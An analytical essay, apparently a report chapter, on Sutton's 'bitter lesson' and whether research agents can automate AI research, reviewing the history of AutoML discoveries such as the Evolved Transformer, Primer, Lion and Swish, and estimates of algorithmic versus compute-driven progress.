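He also gave his most definite verdict on language models, calling them both a positive and a negative example. He said they could scale enormously at first because a model could "drink in the internet", but the finite supply of human text would later hold them back. He called them an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, but said language makes up about a quarter of intelligence. He is harsher in undated remarks in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, where he predicts that people will one day see language models as a "momentary fixation of the world".

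The Sequoia Capital interviewers asked whether synthetic data (training material that programs generate) could make up for the shortage of human text. Sutton called this a big mistake because the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so a simulated world will always be small and partly wrong. Khurram Javed, his former student, added that people have to decide which synthetic data is any good. He asked who would generate it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation.

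Someone who believes in research agents would answer that if agents can write, test and select training data, the human bottleneck Javed describes disappears. Javed therefore assumes that research has not yet been automated. Sutton's objection is harder to answer, but it applies less to machine learning than to most subjects. A simulated drone is only a rough guide to a real one, whereas an agent that trains a small network to compare two optimisers gets a real result from a real network. The doubt is whether that result holds for large networks.

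Sutton now has a financial stake in his criticism of how leading laboratories train language models. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. But he was making the same criticism before his new company, Oak Lab, existed. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) presents a talk based on his paper with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. In the paper, the two expect AI to move from learning from human data to learning through its own interactions.

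### Rogers on human data

Anna Rogers, who works on natural language processing, goes further than Sutton in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), where she argues that language models work because of the scale of human data, and not just computation. She distinguishes a "soft" reading of Sutton's essay, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. She doubts that many researchers in her field seriously hold the hard reading, and asks whether language models support even the soft one.

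Rogers's answer depends on whose knowledge counts. Sutton was writing about the knowledge that researchers build into their systems. This leaves what she calls a loophole, because a researcher can build in nothing and still train on material that is full of other people's knowledge. She thinks the examples from chess and Go have misled readers. A game program can generate as many games as it needs and choose which positions to learn from, and every result is correct. Text has to come from people first, its quality depends on why they wrote it, and developers must train on what exists. Synthetic text has the same problem, since the model that generates it learned from people too.

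In Rogers's view, scaling has therefore increased the dependence on human knowledge. She points to "data ablations", in which developers test different mixtures of training text and keep whichever does best on chosen benchmarks. To her this resembles the old practice of writing rules by hand, except that the developer picks hundreds of examples in place of each rule. Choosing examples this way covers common cases well, because a few patterns make up most of language, but it misses many rare patterns, and nobody knows which ones. In her slides for the conference, she asks why scaling also requires more data if more compute is the solution.

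The work on data is real, and how much of past progress it explains would have to be measured. But her comparison with hand-written rules goes too far. Writing a grammar rule requires understanding the grammar, whereas picking the best of ten mixtures of web pages only requires comparing their scores, which a program can do. *Neural architecture search* chose layouts this way, and nothing prevents a research agent from choosing data the same way. Her argument shows that language models depend on people who write, but not that they depend on people who do machine-learning research, and only dependence on those researchers would be an obstacle to automating their work.

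### Learning from text and learning from experience

Two of Sutton's four examples, speech recognition and computer vision, also count against treating all human data as built-in knowledge. He credits deep learning's success in speech recognition to more computation "together with learning on huge training sets", and people had to make and transcribe the recordings in those sets. The vision networks he praises learned largely from photographs that people had labelled. Disqualifying language models because they learn from human data would mean disqualifying both of these examples too.

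Written text still supplies a network with more human knowledge than image labels do. A label on a photograph identifies a dog, but the network has to learn how to recognise one. Text contains people's theories and reasoning as well as their conclusions. A language model that proposes a change to an optimiser may have discovered something, or it may be repeating an idea from a paper that nobody followed up. A repeated idea is also useful to a laboratory that wants a better optimiser, but the supply of such ideas could run out.

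A few days after the interview appeared, Patel replied to Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He argues that imitation and reinforcement learning form a continuum, and that a model of what people say gives a program a useful start towards a model of the world. He compares human text to fossil fuels, an analogy he takes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The supply of fossil fuels will not last, but an economy could not have gone from water wheels to solar panels without them. His best example is Go, where AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, was already superhuman. AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself, was better, but it also used far more compute. The human games had not harmed AlphaGo, but they stopped being useful at a larger scale.

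This shows that starting from human knowledge does not always turn out badly, contrary to Sutton's claim. It is a weaker answer to his point about habit. A laboratory could later drop the human data, as DeepMind did, but it might by then have built so much around language models that it never tries.

Laboratories now also train models extensively on experience. After training a model on text, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and successful attempts become more likely. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes doing this with models of two sizes, without giving them worked examples first. The smaller model, with 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), needed a hand-designed reward to learn to structure its answers and check its own work, while the larger, with a trillion, learned to do both without one. The paper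 titles this section "A Bitter Lesson", and the result fits Sutton's pattern of hand-built help becoming unnecessary at scale.

The comparison covers only two models, and this kind of reinforcement learning starts from a network already trained on human text. People still choose the problems and decide how to check the answers. Rogers cites Sutskever's view that reinforcement learning, as laboratories now practise it, takes more knowledge engineering than training on text did. Even so, a model that improves by attempting problems is no longer limited to what people have written about them.

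Sutton allows an exception for mathematics. In his interview with Patel, he accepted that a program can have a real goal in mathematics, which is to find the proof, and can compute the consequences of each step. He said the empirical world is different because its consequences have to be learned. Machine-learning research falls between the two. Nobody can deduce whether a new optimiser will work, but an agent can find out by running it, and often gets a numerical result within minutes.

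This makes a research agent a better fit for Sutton's ideas than a language model on its own. He described the scalable method to Patel as "You try things, you see what works." According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he objects that ordinary generative AI cannot evaluate and develop its own results. Its output is usually good because the source material is good, and novel output departs from that material. Karpathy's loop provides the missing evaluation by testing every change.

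The loop lacks lasting learning. The agent can read the record of its past experiments, but the language model's weights stay the same, so running more experiments does not make it a better researcher in the way that years of practice improve a person. Developers can train the next model on such records. For Sutton that would be a poor substitute for a program that learns all the time, but it may be enough for premise 4, which requires agents to improve as compute grows but not necessarily while they work.

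### If a different kind of agent does the automating

If Sutton is right that language models will stall when the supply of human knowledge runs out, premise 3 would fail. Premises 1 and 2 would still hold, and they would still support the expectation that some AI system will take over the design of AI systems. The bitter lesson would then favour automating research, but it would not favour the agents that laboratories are using to do it.

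Sutton seems to hold something close to this position. In a speech reported by The Decoder, he called for AI scientists to share people's goals and for the full automation of discovery. He also thinks current machine learning depends too much on its researchers. When Patel said that language models generalise well, meaning that what they learn on one problem helps with others, Sutton replied that nothing in the training algorithm causes this. He said "the researchers did it" by trying different designs until one generalised.

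His proposed replacement would take over some of that work. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns continually in every part and keeps forming new abstractions. The agent also learns a separate step size for each weight, which controls how far that weight moves in an update. AutoML programs tune a similar setting, the learning rate, from outside and before training begins. Sutton's agent would do that piece of research itself for as long as it runs. He told Sequoia Capital that he hoped to have much better continual learning within a couple of years. Oak Lab has yet to show that the whole design works, while research agents built on language models already run experiments every day.

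Those agents might also find a replacement for language models. Patel's comparison with fossil fuels suggests that language models would do the research that makes them obsolete. But Javed told Sequoia's interviewers that performance will almost certainly get worse before it gets better when people move to the new kind of algorithm, and that the big laboratories are too tied to their products to accept this. An agent that keeps only changes that improve the score has the same difficulty, because it would throw away the first version of a better algorithm after five minutes.

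Clune warned in 2019 that when a goal is very ambitious, rewarding a program for its score tends to lead it into dead ends. Paying engineers to heat food faster and faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. This is why Meta Agent Search keeps its unsuccessful designs. In one run on visual puzzles, the best scaffold combined three ideas from the fifth, eleventh and twelfth attempts, none of which had scored well when it first appeared. But El and colleagues found that a full archive did more harm than good on their benchmarks, so it is uncertain how well language models can build on such designs.

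Building in knowledge has been a losing strategy partly because the supply of researchers grows slowly while compute grows exponentially. Patel also suggested to Sutton that if AI systems become researchers, their number will grow as fast as compute does, and it might then make sense to have millions of them craft specialised solutions by hand. On this view, successfully automating research would make the lesson stop applying.

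Sutton was not persuaded. He said AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge, and he asked why a system that learns well from experience would want other agents' expertise. When Patel pressed him, he declined to defend the lesson as a law. He called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not hold for the next seventy years just because it had held for the last seventy. He was more interested in whether an AI that gets more computing power should use it to make itself more capable or to send out a copy to learn something new and report back. He did not know the answer. A laboratory already faces a version of that choice when it has to divide its chips between training a larger model and running more research agents.

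## The historical record: what happened to AutoML's discoveries as models grew

Ten years ago, Google's researchers could use their chips to train a larger network or to search for a better one. People who say that AutoML "lost to scale" have this period in mind. Each of the best-known searches produced a particular discovery, and researchers later tested several of these on larger models. Most did not last, though for different reasons. One search saved at least as much compute as it used, and another led to a function that many of the leading open language models now use.

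### Image classifiers and a recurrent cell

The search in Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* would have taken a single GPU between 46 and 61 years. It designed networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer, the controller chose the filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from four options. After 12,800 trial networks and some adjustments by hand, the best network had an error rate of 3.65%. DenseNet, a human design, had reached 3.74% while running slightly slower, and another version of DenseNet had reached 3.46%, better than the search's best result.

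Much of the improvement came from making the network bigger. The design found by the search had an error rate of 4.47% with 7.1 million parameters. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which increased the parameter count to 37.4 million and cut the error rate to 3.65%.

Size also mattered for AmoebaNet. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) presented it as the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-designed ones. At equal size, it was about as accurate as networks from other searches, but a larger version set a record accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. AmoebaNet is a convolutional network for images, so it was not directly useful for language models. But Google's researchers later reused its search algorithm, which favours younger candidates over older ones, on the Transformer.

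Zoph and Le had also searched for a recurrent cell, the component that a recurrent network applies to each word of a text in turn. Their menu allowed about 6 × 10¹⁶ different cells, and they let the controller try 15,000. On the Penn Treebank, a small benchmark for language models, the best cell had a perplexity of 62.4, while the previous best network had 66.0. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.)

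That lead lasted eight months, until Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used an automatic program to tune the LSTM, a recurrent cell that people had designed in the 1990s. The tuned LSTM beat the newer cell. A table in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) gives its perplexity as 58.3 with 24 million parameters, fewer than half the searched model's 54 million. Hyperparameter optimisation, another branch of AutoML, had revealed that the search's earlier win was over badly tuned competitors. Growth in compute did not cause the reversal. Transformers later replaced both kinds of cell in large language models.

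### The Evolved Transformer in larger models

In 2019 David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang tried to improve the Transformer with an evolutionary search. The search started from copies of the original design and could rearrange the parts and add new ones, such as convolutions. According to *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), it ran on 200 TPUs (Google's AI chips). The resulting Evolved Transformer scored 29.8 on English-to-German translation, compared with 29.2 for a well-tuned ordinary Transformer. The scores measure overlap with human translations.

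Two Google studies then tested the design outside the setting where the search had found it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase, with a baseline of 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and matched each variant to the baseline in parameters or computation where they could. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned it on question answering, summarisation and a set of language-understanding tasks. They also trained each variant separately on translation.

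Most of the changes did not help. The Evolved Transformer had a final loss (prediction error) of 1.863, slightly worse than the baseline's 1.838, and trained about 12% more slowly. It scored higher than the baseline on language understanding (73.7 against 71.7) but much lower on summarisation (10.8 against 17.8). On English-to-German translation, the task used in the search that produced it, both scored about 26.6.

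Narang and colleagues tested only one size, so different codebases and settings could explain that result. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) varied the size, training more than 100 models from about ten families, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. Only one of the designs, the Evolved Transformer, came from AutoML. SuperGLUE in the table is a set of language-understanding tasks, and higher scores are better.

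| Size (parameters of Transformer / Evolved Transformer) | Loss, Transformer | Loss, Evolved | SuperGLUE, Transformer | SuperGLUE, Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 / 19 million) | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60 / 79 million) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (223 / 218 million) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (738 million / 1.0 billion) | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2.9 / 2.2 billion) | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

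On SuperGLUE, the Evolved Transformer was marginally ahead of the ordinary Transformer at the two smallest sizes and behind at the three larger ones. At the largest size it had fewer parameters but needed more computation for each pass through the network. Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each model family's performance as compute increased. The ordinary Transformer's line was the steepest, with a slope of 0.28 on the fine-tuned tasks, compared with 0.22 for the Evolved Transformer. These results are the best evidence in the record that an AutoML discovery lost value as models grew.

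Several human designs scaled even worse. Performer, which uses a cheaper form of attention, improved its loss by only 2.7% between the base and large sizes, while the Transformer improved by 8.4%. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, got worse as it grew. Human changes that left most of the Transformer alone scaled better, and a version with gated layers (described below) scored 82.9 on SuperGLUE at the largest size, ahead of both designs in the table. People also designed most of the changes that failed in Narang and colleagues' study. These two studies show that proposed improvements to the Transformer rarely hold up, whether they come from people or from automated search.

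That was still true in 2026. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 other changes, nearly all from after 2020, on models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times to see how much scores varied by chance. After a correction for making 19 comparisons, only two changes were clearly better than the baseline. One of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters in each of three attempts.

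The same experiments give some support for searching on small models. Seven changes that had looked at least slightly helpful at 1.2 billion parameters completed training at 3 billion, and all seven still beat the baseline. However, the best of the seven at the smaller size ranked sixth at the larger one. Tests on the smaller model were therefore a fair guide to whether a change would help, but a poor guide to which would help most. The increase from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters is also small compared with the increase from a five-minute experiment to a frontier model.

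### Primer and Lion

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) ran a much less restricted search than So's earlier work. It used an evolutionary algorithm to rewrite the Transformer as a program made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. The search tried about 25,000 programs and scored each on how well it predicted text within a fixed training budget. The winning program, also called Primer, matched the ordinary Transformer's quality with less than half the compute on the search task, where models had about 35 million parameters.

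Most of the gain came from two changes. One squares the output of the ReLU, the function max(0, *x*) that the original Transformer applies between two of its layers. The other adds a small convolution inside the attention mechanism, so that each position also uses information from the positions just before it.

People had to clean up the winning program. It also multiplied some values by −1.12, which made no difference. Its unusually wide layers helped greatly at 35 million parameters but less in larger models, and for that reason So and colleagues left them out. The search had again found something that suited small networks, but this time the researchers noticed before recommending it.

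So and colleagues then tested Primer at larger sizes. With 537 million parameters, it matched the original version of T5, a Google language model, using 4.2 times less compute. It needed about half the compute to match a Transformer that already had the best human-designed improvements. With 1.9 billion parameters, it needed a third of the compute to match a Transformer similar to a small GPT-3. They attribute the apparent growth in savings with scale partly to having trained models of a fixed size for longer. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, the savings factor stayed roughly constant, so the gain did not shrink as compute grew.

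Primer has had a modest influence on large models. Neither of its main changes is part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues describe, which Llama, Qwen, Mistral and other open models share. NVIDIA did use one of them, squared ReLU, in its Nemotron-4 language models of 2024. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the standard choice with squared ReLU, the average benchmark score rose by about half a point at 1.2 billion parameters and by almost one point at 3 billion. They trained each version only once, and the gain at 1.2 billion was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, the results suggest that the change has some value five years later.

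Lion, an optimiser, came from a similar search over short programs. It moves every weight by the same amount in each step, in a direction set by combining the current gradient (the slope that shows how changing a weight would affect the error) with a running average of earlier gradients. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lion cut the compute for training an image model by up to five times and for image-generating diffusion models by up to 2.3 times. On language models it did about as well as Adam, the usual optimiser, or somewhat better. Google used it in the system that predicts which search ads people will click.

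Developers of large language models had less reason to switch to Lion, and most have kept AdamW or moved to Muon, both designed by people. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, raises the question of whether an optimiser discovered on small tasks will carry over to full-scale training, and advises careful checks at several model sizes. Lion did carry over to a large commercial system, and its advantage in language models was smaller to begin with, so its limited use there does not mean that it failed to scale.

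### Swish, SiLU and SwiGLU

Swish is the AutoML discovery with the best claim to have survived. It is an activation function, the simple function that a network applies to numbers as they pass between layers. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, had a program build formulas from a menu of about 35 mathematical operations and try them in small image networks. The best formula was

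Swish(*x*) = *x* · σ(β*x*),

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and β is a number that can be fixed or learned. Swapping ReLU for Swish in two larger networks raised their accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points. Ramachandran and colleagues compare this with the 1.3 points that people had gained from a year of enlarging and tuning one of those designs.

But when β is 1, Swish is the same function as the SiLU, which Elfwing and colleagues had proposed months earlier in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried it in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) and found it usually better than ReLU but worse than their own function, GELU. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge the match with Elfwing's function. They added the adjustable β, but it hardly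 mattered in their tests on CIFAR-10, where fixing β at 1 did at least as well in all three networks.

The menu also made Swish easy to find. One entry was σ(*x*₁) · *x*₂, which multiplies one number by the sigmoid of another. The program only had to choose this entry and use the same *x* for both inputs.

Language models use the function as part of SwiGLU, a gated layer that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced. The layer multiplies its input *x* by two separate weight matrices, *W* and *V*, applies Swish to one result, and multiplies the two results together element by element:

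SwiGLU(*x*) = Swish(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*.

One half acts as a gate, controlling how much of the other half passes through. Shazeer fixed β at 1, so the function in his experiments is the SiLU. He compared several versions at equal size and computation, and Narang and colleagues repeated the comparison.

| Version of the layer | Loss in Shazeer's test | Loss in Narang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 | 1.838 |
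| Swish, no gate | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| Gate with GELU | 1.633 | 1.792 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 | 1.789 |

Without a gate, Swish was slightly worse than ReLU, which it was supposed to replace. Even with no activation function, the gate, which people had invented, gave 71% of SwiGLU's improvement in Shazeer's test and 82% in the repeat. GELU, a human design, worked as well as Swish inside the gate, and Zhao and colleagues found no difference between the two at 1.2 billion parameters. AutoML therefore contributed only Swish to SwiGLU, a replaceable part that people had already discovered. But Shazeer took Swish from the search paper, so the search probably helped to make it known.

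Shazeer found SwiGLU, a lasting improvement, by informed trial and error, which is also how an agent works. His discovery is therefore a better precedent for research agents than the program's discovery of Swish. He combined known components, trained each version and kept the ones that worked. He offered no theory of why they worked and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood.

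### Two explanations

AutoML has mattered little to large language models, and this is commonly explained in two ways. One explanation is that compute was better used on larger models than on search, which would count against agents too. The other is that the search spaces had human knowledge built into them, a problem that agents may not have, since they can write any code.

| Discovery | What the program could vary | Use in large language models | Which explanation fits |
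|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's networks and cell | Layer settings; cells modelled on the LSTM | None known | Both |
| AmoebaNet | Parts of a convolutional network | None known | Both |
| Evolved Transformer | Arrangement of a Transformer's parts | None known | The first in part, because its advantage vanished with size |
| Primer | Almost any program, starting from the Transformer | Squared ReLU in a few models | Neither |
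| Lion | Short programs for updating weights | Limited | Neither |
| Swish | Formulas from a fixed menu | Widespread, inside SwiGLU | Neither, since it survived |

The early image searches support the first explanation, because so much of the improvement came from enlarging the networks. Primer is a counterexample. The details in So and colleagues' paper imply that the search took roughly 30,000 hours of chip time: about 27,500 to evaluate 25,000 candidates, at an average of 1.1 hours each, and 2,400 to retrain the best 100 for a day each. Training a single model with 1.9 billion parameters took them about 72,000 hours on newer, faster chips.

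Spending the 30,000 hours on that training run instead would have given it at most 1.4 times as much compute. Using Primer was equivalent to giving the baseline Transformer about three times as much compute at that size, or a strengthened Transformer about twice as much at a smaller size. Even a laboratory that trained only one such model would have done better to search. This calculation leaves out failed searches and the work of developing the method, which could be considerable. But a successful search only has to be run once, and the compute it saves increases with each larger training run, so searching becomes more worthwhile as compute grows.

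This holds only if the discovery works at the larger size, and the Evolved Transformer shows that it may not. The choice of test was a bigger problem than the compute the search used, because a search that scores small models will select whatever suits small models. Research agents that rely on five-minute training runs have the same problem. Testing only the best candidates at several sizes would take far less compute than running the entire search on large models.

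The second explanation accounts for the discoveries that AutoML never made. Zoph and Le searched over recurrent cells that processed words one at a time and had a memory copied from the LSTM, so no combination of choices in their search space could produce a Transformer. Much of AutoML's success also came from the design of the search spaces. In several analyses cited by So and colleagues, random search performed well in spaces of this kind, which suggests that the people who designed them had already excluded most of the bad options. The search method still added something, since Zoph and Le's controller beat random search in their own test.

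Removing the restrictions did not lead to a breakthrough in Primer, just as it had not in AutoML-Zero. In Primer's search space, 78% of random programs of the Transformer's length broke down within five minutes of training. The search had to start from the Transformer, and after 25,000 trials it had produced a better Transformer. Swish, the most widely used of the six discoveries, came from one of the narrowest search spaces. Human-designed search spaces therefore explain why AutoML did not find the next Transformer, but they do not explain why only some of its discoveries lasted.

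Recent work with language models points to the same trade-off between freedom and guidance. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, note that architecture search still depends on search spaces that experts must rebuild by hand for each task. They had a language model write a network and mark which parts a conventional search program could replace. The language model found strong designs quickly but soon stopped improving, and switching to the conventional program at that point brought further gains. This suggests that writing free code is a good way to reach a promising region, but that a bounded search can still explore it better.

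Language models do not search well in every space. *LM-Searcher* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found better networks in a simple space for CIFAR-10 but could not beat random search in a larger one for image generation. Current models are much stronger, so this is weak evidence about today's agents. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes 3,106 experiments on models of molecules and of language, in which all 41 of the agent's discoveries carried over from one domain to another. Even so, the paper recommends letting an agent tune only settings when the data have a small vocabulary and short sequences. Success across domains also does not show that a discovery will carry over to much larger models, as the Evolved Transformer failed to do.

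Six famous cases cannot settle which explanation is right. They are not independent, because Quoc Le was an author of all six and Google's researchers did nearly all the work. They are also famous because they succeeded at first, whereas searches that find nothing rarely lead to papers. Adoption is also a poor measure of merit, because a laboratory with a reliable training recipe may ignore a real but small improvement. Narang and colleagues also noticed that several of the changes that helped came from the codebase they were using.

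The most important comparison would be between AutoML and people using the same compute. Zhao and colleagues count about five changes that made a meaningful difference among the more than 40 that Narang and colleagues tested. If about one in eight human ideas succeeds, AutoML's record of one widely used function and two partial successes out of six is not obviously bad, even allowing for how the six were chosen. The clearest difference is in the best discoveries, as AutoML produced nothing comparable to the human-designed Transformer.

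## Measurements of how much progress came from algorithms and how much from computing power

Several groups have tried to measure how much algorithmic discoveries have contributed to AI compared with growth in compute, which a handful of famous examples cannot show. In their early estimates, algorithms accounted for a large share of progress. Newer experiments suggest that much of this apparent algorithmic progress came from scaling up a few important designs, and much of the rest from better training data.

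### Estimates of the yearly rate

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to track how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold in seven years. Language models offer fewer clean comparisons, and a badly chosen pair can give absurd results. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b make a better pair because OpenAI trained both with about the same compute. The much newer gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on a broad test of academic knowledge, which implies an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

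Other researchers fit a statistical model that relates the performance of many language models to their compute and release date. They count any improvement that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress, so the term covers better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI has collected four estimates, mostly for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| Researchers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
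|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold (overall guess; the median estimate was 16-fold) | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because developers often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the top score on any benchmark. The 2024 estimate also assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best algorithms, correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress about tenfold, according to a calculation that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

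Records of past models are also limited because nobody kept using the old algorithms as compute grew. To find out how much an old algorithm would have gained from more compute, someone has to train a model with it at that larger scale.

### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

According to the 2024 estimate, algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that total by experiment. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

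The differences were small. Normalising the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87. AdamW, the usual optimiser, gave a gain of 1.67 over the simplest alternative, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. SwiGLU gave a gain of 1.17 over GELU, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The separate gains also did not multiply when components were combined. Multiplying them predicted that the modern network would have an advantage of 3.55 over one with four components reverted together, but the researchers measured only 1.33. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9. Reading the training curves differently gives 2.7 and 5.9, so the exact shortfall is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T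 engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts do not suit the engine, so a mechanic who judged by that test would give the modern engine too much credit.

The same problem affects the hypothetical agents whose monthly gains of 1.12 times multiplied to 4 times in a year. An agent that makes each change on top of the earlier ones, as Karpathy's does, measures the combined effect directly. But a laboratory that runs many agents in parallel and multiplies their separate results will probably overestimate the total.

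Even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenisers (programs that split text into pieces) and mixture of experts, the total for small models came to about 76. To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, tuning the learning rate for each design. They assumed that no model can get its loss below 1.9, since text is never fully predictable, and fitted a curve to the remainder:

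*L* − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−α).

A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. With two curves of this form, the gain of the new design over the old one is

*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − α_old/α_new),

which here is about *C*^0.28. The Transformer's gain therefore nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. On the fitted curves it is 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. Put another way, ten times the compute improves a Transformer as much as 24 times the compute improves an LSTM.

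One other change with a gain that depended on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between network size and training text, which required no new network design. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger network. Two years later a DeepMind team, which trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the network and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's formula to calculate how much compute the older advice wasted. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many developers followed the older advice.

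The extrapolated gains over an LSTM are as follows for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is the logarithm of that gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
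| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88%. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000, and the difference could come from better data, the many small innovations they did not test, or errors in the extrapolation. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold. Moore's law alone would improve hardware about 32-fold in a decade, so for very small models, hardware may have improved more than algorithms.

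The extrapolation spans a roughly hundred-thousand-fold increase in compute, from the largest LSTM in the experiments to the year's typical large model, so small errors in α become very large errors in the total. The total would be 485 if the difference between the two values of α were 25% smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI quotes, extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP and reported a total of over 20,000. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these variations, so that conclusion is firmer than any of the totals.

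The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. Melis and colleagues showed in 2017 that an LSTM could look obsolete just because nobody had tuned it properly. The experiments also leave out everything after 2023 and do not cover training models to reason at length, which, by another estimate, is equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute.

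### Progress against different baselines

If a gain depends on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share a design but use increasing amounts of compute. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, every model in the series has the same gain of 2, so algorithmic progress is zero. Compared with an LSTM, the gain rises by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger size.

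Nobody in this example discovers anything after the first year. A forecaster who saw only the 63% might conclude that researchers had been finding improvements steadily and that agents would find them faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this mistake accounts for most of the 2024 estimate, often quoted as a halving of the necessary compute every eight months.

More compute produced the yearly 63% gain only because the Transformer had been invented. An LSTM with the same compute would have improved much less, so compute alone doesn't explain the progress.

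### Gains that shrink as models grow

The Evolved Transformer's advantage seems to have shrunk with scale, and researchers have studied this effect more closely in optimisers. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuning each separately. The fastest, including Muon, adjust each layer's table of weights as a whole, whereas AdamW adjusts each weight individually. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. By extending the fitted curves to 7 billion parameters, the researchers predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW.

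Many inventors of optimisers had claimed to double training speed. Wen and colleagues got the same speedup from AdamW by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, so some of the claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. A research agent that starts from a poor baseline can make the same mistake and log an impressive series of gains.

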